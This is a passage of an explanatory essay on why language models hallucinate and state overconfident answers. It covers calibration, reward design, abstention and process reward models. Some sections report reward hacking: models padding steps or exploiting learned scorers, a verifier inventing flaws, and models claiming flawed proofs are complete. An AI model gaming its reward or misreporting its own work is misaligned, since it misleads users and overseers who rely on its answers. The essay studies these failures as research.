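OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge. But o3 made twice as many false claims as o1 despite having more world knowledge. OpenAI noted that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and called for more research into the cause. On the figures above, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where o3 was wrong on 51% and o1 on 44%.

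These results show that training a model to recognize its mistakes doesn't guarantee fewer false claims. They don't compare models that check with models that don't, since all three are reasoning models. Answering questions about people mostly depends on knowing the fact, so the decision to answer at all seems to matter more than how carefully the model rereads its answer.

Models from 2026 know much more, but they still involve a trade-off between answering and declining. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web edition of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, without search. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure about 12.9% and got 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither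 could look anything up. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, a much milder version of o3's pattern, and its net score was slightly lower.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. A model can raise its accuracy by learning more facts or by guessing more often, so a ranking that counts only correct answers doesn't show whether the model hallucinates less.

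Models seem to make fewer errors in everyday use than on these deliberately hard tests. Aigazine, summarizing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were false in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5 (all with thinking on). But a long answer contains many claims, and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses had at least one major error. Aigazine doesn't mention whether the models could search, so the improvement could come from better knowledge, checking or sources.

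TrapQA shows more clearly what outside information adds, because the same models answered the same questions with and without it. When the researchers put profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking level made no errors. Claude with low thinking went from 699 errors to 5. Using a supplied profile is easier than searching, because a model with a search tool has to realize that it needs to look something up and then find a page that answers the question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it may still guess if the search fails, and search doesn't help with miscounted letters.

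Even when given both profiles, DeepSeek without reasoning chose the wrong scientist 99 times.

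## Does the omission explain overconfidence?

A false answer does less harm when it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Finished text tends to leave out such warnings, as when the fact-checker dropped her "almost certainly". The omission hypothesis therefore predicts that models will sound sure whether or not they are right.

The confidence a model expresses in words, from "I'm not sure, maybe" to "I'm 90% certain", can differ from its internal confidence, which is the probability it gives each possible answer. Users normally don't see these probabilities. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45 may still state the first without hedging.

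Either kind is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. With perfect calibration, it would get 54 of the first group right and 24 of the second. If it gets 45 and 24, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and accurate in the second. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages these gaps:

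$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Each $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, *N* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In the example, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A model can have a low error without knowing much. If it gives each of four options 25% and is right a quarter of the time, its error is zero.

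### Probabilities before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had no training beyond pretraining. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often each option was right, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. When models proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, the probability they gave to "true" was also well calibrated, provided the prompt included some examples.

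OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but post-training significantly reduced its calibration.

Next-token prediction should produce good calibration because, as with the error bound for base models, a miscalibrated model can lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. If each answer is simply right or wrong, its average loss is

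$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. This works even if the text states every date without expressing doubt, because assigning too much probability to a wrong date still increases the loss.

To test this on open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, but it made pretrained models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right even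 when it made up a modest share of the samples.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It measured their confidence in every MMLU answer option in four ways. The table gives the average calibration error across the six models, calculated from the published figures. The results for the post-trained versions are those in their usual chat format.

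| Measure of confidence | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" for each option | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all four measures worse. In the first row, 0.13 of the increase came from the post-training and 0.03 from the chat format. These results count against pretraining text as the main cause of overconfidence, because the models had already been trained on all of it when their probabilities were best.

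The lower half of the table supports the omission hypothesis more. Pretrained models were already bad at stating their confidence, so pretraining seems to give a model good probabilities without teaching it to put them into words. However, the researchers asked about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong. A model that always answered "80%" would have an error of 0.55.

Stated confidence isn't always the worse of the two, either. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the percentages GPT-4 stated were substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. That held even after the researchers rescaled the probabilities with a single exponent β:

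$$\tilde{p}_i \propto p_i^{\,\beta}$$

An exponent of 0.5, for example, turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. Kadavath and colleagues had more success with this kind of adjustment, which made their post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests. At least in those models, post-training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them.

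Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a counterpart to Tsui's self-correction blind spot. They placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the post-trained open models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in their own turn, and GPT-5.2's was 11 points higher. The researchers had supplied the answers, so the extra confidence couldn't have come from work the model had done. Moving an answer to the user's message usually improved calibration without retraining.

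### What users see

Few users ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined answers to MMLU questions from nine models in the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. By default, only about 5% of the answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. The figure may be higher in ordinary conversation, because exam questions that end in "Answer:" encourage a bare letter. The models also date from 2023.

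When the prompt explicitly asked for an expression of certainty or doubt, 65% of answers contained one. Across all the prompts that went beyond the plain question, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often (53%) than those that expressed doubt (32%) or random guesses (25%), but nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong.

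Leaving out doubt has much the same effect on readers as claiming to be certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and equally often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

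To find out where the confident wording came from, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-3. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning both expressed doubt more often than certainty. The version that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed certainty more often. In this training, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. So the pretraining text had supplied plenty of expressions of doubt, as the hedges on Stack Exchange would suggest, and later training suppressed them.

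An open reward model showed the bias clearly, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. The differences were much smaller in the human choices behind it. Doubt appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and certainty in 2.72% and 2.95%. Raters therefore marked down doubtful answers without favouring emphatic ones. Some of the doubtful answers may have been worse, since writers hedge more when they know less, but a reward model could still learn to penalize the hedge itself.

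### Why guessing pays

Right-or-wrong tests add to the pressure from raters because they reward guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so even a 1% chance is worth taking. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

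Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second model guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70. A developer who compares the two scores will keep the second model, although it made 30 false statements and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

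$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. On the imaginary test, the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

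The question has to state the threshold because a model that should guess under one threshold should not guess under another. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little good while the most influential scores still reward guessing.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration. Both papers explain why a developer might end up with an overconfident model, but neither measures how much overconfidence comes from grading. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test because its training signal is the grade.

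### Changing the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

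If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Some other penalties would instead encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the square, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give that instead.

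The researchers trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed at least one of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares the results on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
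|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63.0% of the time would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. At 53.9% accuracy, its error would be 0.46. Both match the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so it must have claimed near certainty almost every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell below the pretrained model's only because it got more answers right. (Its training had never asked for a confidence figure, which it gave only when the researchers tested it.)

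RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its error was about half the pretrained model's but still large, at 0.21. Right-or-wrong rewards also can't be the only cause of overconfident statements, because the pretrained model already had an error of 0.53.

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the effects of these changes separately. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Writing about uncertainty therefore helped little unless training had rewarded the model for getting its confidence right.

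Written examples did improve calibration in another experiment. Before RLCR training on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. On other subjects, the calibration error was 0.18 with this step and 0.25 without it. But accuracy was also lower, at 43.8% instead of 50.9%, possibly because the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

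### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Sometimes a model should abstain from answering, such as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lacked essential details or rested on a false premise, and others had no known answer. A response counted as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. A small Llama model classified the responses, and it matched the human labels on 88% of a labelled sample.

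Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned for reasoning, s1.1 and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary assistants they came from, even though reasoning models spend longer examining a question. They did worse even in mathematics, where they sometimes invented numbers missing from the problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its rate of abstaining stayed flat on one set and fell on another.

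When the judge also read the reasoning traces, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models often expressed doubt there and still ended with a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that a habit of rechecking may not lead a model to admit doubt in its answers, since the developers of s1.1 had deliberately trained it to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length.

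Research on stated confidence is more mixed. According to Damani and colleagues, Mei and others (2025) found that deeper reasoning can make reasoning models more overconfident. But that study and one by Yoon and others (2025) also found that introspection and slow thinking can improve calibration. A simple prompt describing when not to answer also made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

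Kirichenko and colleagues also compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question. So did the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's or models' choices between answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards then made it abstain less often. Preference training therefore doesn't always suppress doubt, even if it did in GPT-3.

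### Fine-tuning examples are finished text too

A defender of the omission hypothesis can accept almost all of this and still argue that the omission occurs later, in supervised fine-tuning. The example responses used at that stage are finished text, which is Tsui's explanation for the missing corrections. A model could also learn from them that an assistant doesn't express doubt, even if it read many hedges in pretraining.

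One result from Tülu 3 fits this explanation well. During supervised fine-tuning, the model became much less likely to abstain on questions that lacked essential details, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that post-trained models were overconfident whichever fine-tuning dataset their developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also attributes worse calibration to supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

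But these last two studies also found a remedy, label smoothing, that leaves the training examples unchanged. It changes the training target so that tokens other than the one in the text get a small share of the probability. In every combination of model and dataset that the 2026 study tested, this reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. If the same polished answers can produce a better-calibrated model under a different loss, at least some of the overconfidence comes from how strongly training pushes the model towards each answer, not from doubts that the answers leave out.

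Other evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning contributes less to overconfidence than the training that follows it. The fine-tuned GPT-3 still expressed doubt more often than certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model and found that the pretrained and fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the one further trained with direct preference optimization. Their theory predicts that fine-tuning preserves calibration, because it uses the same loss as pretraining, but only on questions like those in the training data. This limit may explain why the studies disagree.

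The omission of doubt from training text therefore explains little of the damage to models' internal probabilities. It better explains why models are so bad at putting those probabilities into words. The pretrained models that Damani and Sanz-Guerrero tested already had this problem. Adding examples of people expressing doubt would probably make models hedge more often, but not necessarily when they don't know the answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR taught a model to state its confidence accurately by scoring the model's own answers, without any written examples of doubt.

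## Does rewarding each step teach a model to check?

RLCR scored a model's answer and its stated confidence, but not the reasoning that led to them. Scoring the reasoning as well can expose errors that a right answer hides. Suppose a model has to find 16/64 of 200 grams and writes:

> Step 1: The amount is 16/64 × 200. Step 2: Cancel the 6 on top and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. Step 3: 200 ÷ 4 = 50 grams.

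The answer is right, but step 2 works only by luck. The same trick would wrongly turn 26/63 into 2/3. Outcome supervision bases the training signal only on the final answer, so it fully rewards the solution and makes the model more likely to repeat the trick. Process supervision gives a signal for each step, so it can penalize step 2 and still reward step 1.

Checking may stay outside the model, in a separate scorer that picks the best of many answers. Or the model may train on the scores and learn to check its own answers, which would be needed to fill the gap that the omission hypothesis describes.

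### How a model learns to score steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. After step *i* it gives a probability $r_i$ that the step is right. Its training data has a label $y_i$ for each step, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i)\bigr]$$

An outcome reward model learns from a single label for the whole solution.

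To compare solutions, researchers have to turn the step scores into one number. If the three steps above score 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9, their product is 0.17, the lowest is 0.2 and the last is 0.9. Using the last score makes sense only if the scorer gives low scores to all steps that follow an error.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) published the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Annotators read 1,560 model-written solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. The steps before the mistake counted as right, and the rest counted as wrong.

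The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose one. The table shows the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among problems with the right answer, the share whose chosen solution had at least one wrong step.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reward for final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
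| Imitating written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With voting, rewarding final answers produced about as many right answers as imitation but apparently more faulty reasoning. However, the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate of faulty reasoning falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to see an error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

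Both kinds of reward model helped a lot, and by similar amounts. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. That may be specific to GSM8K, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right whole number. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model, because there were too few step labels to train it from scratch, so the two were certain to be similar.

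At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then tried far more labels on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all of the data, stopped at the first negative one. They mostly saw solutions with wrong final answers that the current scorer rated highly, since the scorer must have missed an error in each. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

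Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, multiplied each solution's step scores, and chose the solution with the highest product. Choosing this way with a process reward model gave a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained small reward models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of people. The small models trained on step labels again chose right answers more often than those trained on outcome labels.

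"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives a scorer little information, while a step label shows where the error is. It suggests that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between process and outcome supervision because they had few step labels. In its small-scale tests too, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

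### Labels without people

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a model that finishes the solution several times from each step. A step's soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the known right answer. Its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a solution to the 200-gram problem contains the false step "16/64 = 1/3". Three of four continuations reach 66.7 grams, but the fourth rechecks the fraction and gets 50. The false step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. The digit-cancelling step gets 1 for both labels because all four of its continuations go from 1/4 to 50. The labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is valid.

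Sampling more continuations can make the hard labels worse. If each continuation from a wrong step has probability *q* of recovering, then with *N* continuations the step gets a false label of 1 with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

When *q* is 0.1, that is 34% for four continuations and 81% for sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. (They got the 86% with a 70-billion-parameter model. The training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model with eight continuations, so they may be noisier.)

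A model that is good at catching errors will recover from more wrong steps, so it will mislabel more of them as right. Larger models still gave better labels overall, presumably because weak ones often fail even after a correct step.

One example in the paper is a problem about a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a fixed amount *d*. The outcome reward model gave 0.84 to a solution with the wrong answer and 0.73 to one with the right answer. Math-Shepherd scored several steps of the wrong solution at 0.53 or below and selected the one with the right answer. But as printed, the solution with the right answer gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*, and Math-Shepherd scored that step 0.85. This could be a misprint. If it isn't, Math-Shepherd gave a high score to a false step in a solution that reached the right answer, which is what its labels would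 train it to do.

### What an outside scorer can do

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their 78.2% result doesn't show whether that model learned to check. Without the scorer, the model makes the same mistakes as before.

Outside checking is still useful. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a toy problem. A generator writes 0s and 1s at random, and the only acceptable output is a string of *D* zeros. On average, the generator needs $D \cdot 2^D$ tokens if a checker sees only finished strings, but 2*D* if a perfect checker can reject each wrong digit as it appears. For a string of 20 digits, that is about 21 million tokens compared with 40.

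Real checkers are imperfect, so Botta and colleagues also let the software erase the last few tokens when a trained checker rejected the text. This improved accuracy and efficiency when a code model wrote test cases. The software does the backtracking and the model just writes again, as in the "retry upon regret" procedure that Ye and colleagues tried on iGSM problems.

How much a scorer adds also depends on the model it is scoring. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, had ten process reward models choose among eight answers from a Qwen mathematics model. At least one of the eight was right 69.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Each scorer picked a right answer 60.0% to 60.8% of the time, whether it was trained on labels from people, on labels from sampled continuations or without labels. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, a small scorer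 judging a larger model's solutions did worse than a simple vote.

### What the model learns from the scores

Wang, Li and colleagues also used their scorer in reinforcement learning, rewarding the model at the end of every step. They then tested the model with one answer per problem and no scorer to choose among answers, so any gains came from changes in the model itself. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When an outcome reward model supplied the reward instead, accuracy reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

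Rewarding each step may improve a model's answers without teaching it to check. As with retry data, a model can score higher by making fewer errors in the first place, and the study counted right answers, not corrections. There is also reason to doubt that early process supervision taught correction, because the labels gave it little credit. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after a major mistake as wrong, even one that identified the mistake and fixed it. OpenAI's labellers usually stopped at the first error, so they seldom reached a correction.

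Combining the step scores into one score for the whole solution can have the same effect. Suppose a model writes a bad step that scores 0.2 and then corrects it. The lowest step score is still 0.2, and the product of the scores cannot rise as steps are added. A solution that corrects the error therefore ranks no higher than one that leaves it uncorrected.

Both problems can be avoided. Under the labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, a step that corrects an earlier mistake can be labelled good. Math-Shepherd's labels should also favour corrections, because a solution is more likely to reach the correct answer after one.

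The way Uesato and colleagues trained their model on step scores gives another reason to doubt that such training teaches checking. At each point the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the software kept the one with the highest score. The model later learned to imitate the resulting solutions, which left out the rejected candidates and all the checking the scorer had done.

### Steps written to please the scorer

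DeepSeek considered process reward models for its reasoning model R1 but decided against them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer will inevitably find ways to raise its score without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the scorer to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and that its failure with them didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

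If training simply adds up the step scores, a model can easily raise its total by padding, since ten trivially true steps earn more than three useful ones. Lightman and colleagues saw something similar early in their data collection, even though no reward encouraged it. When they built solutions one approved step at a time, many got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress.

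Gadetsky and colleagues used a method that credits a solution with roughly its lowest step score, which removes the reward for padding. Training still collapsed when the scores came from a scorer trained on OpenAI's human labels. This happened in under 50 rounds for a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and after several hundred for one with 1.5 billion.

The researchers trained their own scorer without labels for steps or final answers. They put a plus or minus after each step and recorded the probability that an ordinary Qwen assistant gave to each mark. If the probabilities of a plus for three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the chance that the first error is in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, higher than for any other step. The researchers scored many solutions together, which made the judgements more reliable, and trained the scorer to find the most likely position of the first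 error according to the assistant's probabilities.

Both mathematics models finished training against this scorer with no sign of reward hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training on final answers alone. So "inevitably" was too strong a word for reward hacking, although a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both scorers. The researchers haven't fully explained why their scorer was harder to exploit.

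The label-free scorer was built from the probabilities of a Qwen assistant that had never trained on labels for right and wrong steps, yet it was a useful judge. Like the results on the self-correction blind spot, this suggests that the model already had some of the ability to check.

Other researchers try to give the model less to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the weakness that rule-based checks of final answers had removed, so it uses fixed programmatic checks on each step instead. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for claims in the reasoning that a verifier can test, with more weight on the kinds the model most often gets wrong. A method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) rewards good reasoning about code only when the finished program is correct,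 so steps that merely sound good can't make up for a failed result.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess an answer and then test it, because a guess that passes gets the same reward as a proper derivation. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture. If it is right, final-answer rewards encourage a kind of checking, but models can use it to avoid deriving the answer.

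### Scorers that explain themselves

A score of 0.2 marks a step as bad but doesn't include the reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* that this is why step scores, even frequent ones, don't fix ineffective self-reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards until it stopped improving. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions, and its spontaneous rechecking had contributed little to the problems it had learned to solve.

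The researchers then gave the model feedback on those failures and asked it to try again. When they told it only that its solution was wrong, it fixed 7.1% of the questions. Adding the right answer didn't help (6.9%). With a written critique that went through the solution step by step, it fixed 55.4%. The model clearly needed more than a verdict, but it may have copied some of these repairs, since a critique can give away the correct working.

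Scorers also seem to do better when they write out their reasons. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that Zheng and others found that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary models prompted to criticize each step. GenPRM, a 2025 system described in *PRO-Step* (2026), combines the two approaches by writing a rationale before it labels a step.

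Training such a judge may not require step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging whether a solution's outcome was right. The models also got better at judging individual steps in their written thoughts, which fits the earlier finding that an outcome reward model learns to judge step quality by itself. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model solely to judge its own answers, and the model also got better at solving problems.

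### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

In late 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself, this time in proofs, which often have no final answer to grade. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors or 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

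A verifier could still get that reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaw. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. After they added its rating to the reward, the meta-verifier's own average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

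The proof-writing model tended to call its proof correct when asked to write and assess it in one go, even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Yet it could improve a proof when someone else pointed out the flaws. In each round of training, the proof writer began as a copy of the verifier. If this was already true when the researchers noticed the problem, the model had the skill to find flaws but didn't apply it to its own work, much like the models in Tsui's tests.

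Shao, Luo and colleagues responded by paying for the assessment as well as for the proof:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. An output in the wrong format gets no reward. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

| Proof | Model admits the flaws | Model claims it is complete |
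|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | – | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0.24 | 0 |

The model always earns a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a still higher one for fixing it, so it has a reason to look for errors before it finishes. This is the clearest case so far of training that directly rewards checking.

The training seems to have worked. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model its own proof and assessment and asked for a better version, its proofs improved over as many as eight attempts. When it picked the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, its choice was much better than average. DeepSeek's verifier graded these proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with that verifier, so both could have missed some errors. But mathematicians graded its competition proofs. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate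 competition in which the best human score was 90, and judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

Those competition results relied heavily on external software, which kept a pool of 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 assessments of each and fed the criticisms back for up to 16 rounds. The same model wrote and judged the proofs, but the software controlled when it checked them. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of training on proof scores.

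Labelling took less human work as training went on. Confirming that a reported flaw is real is easier than finding one, so the researchers could run many assessments of a proof and keep the criticisms that the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels.

### Scoring the steps of agents

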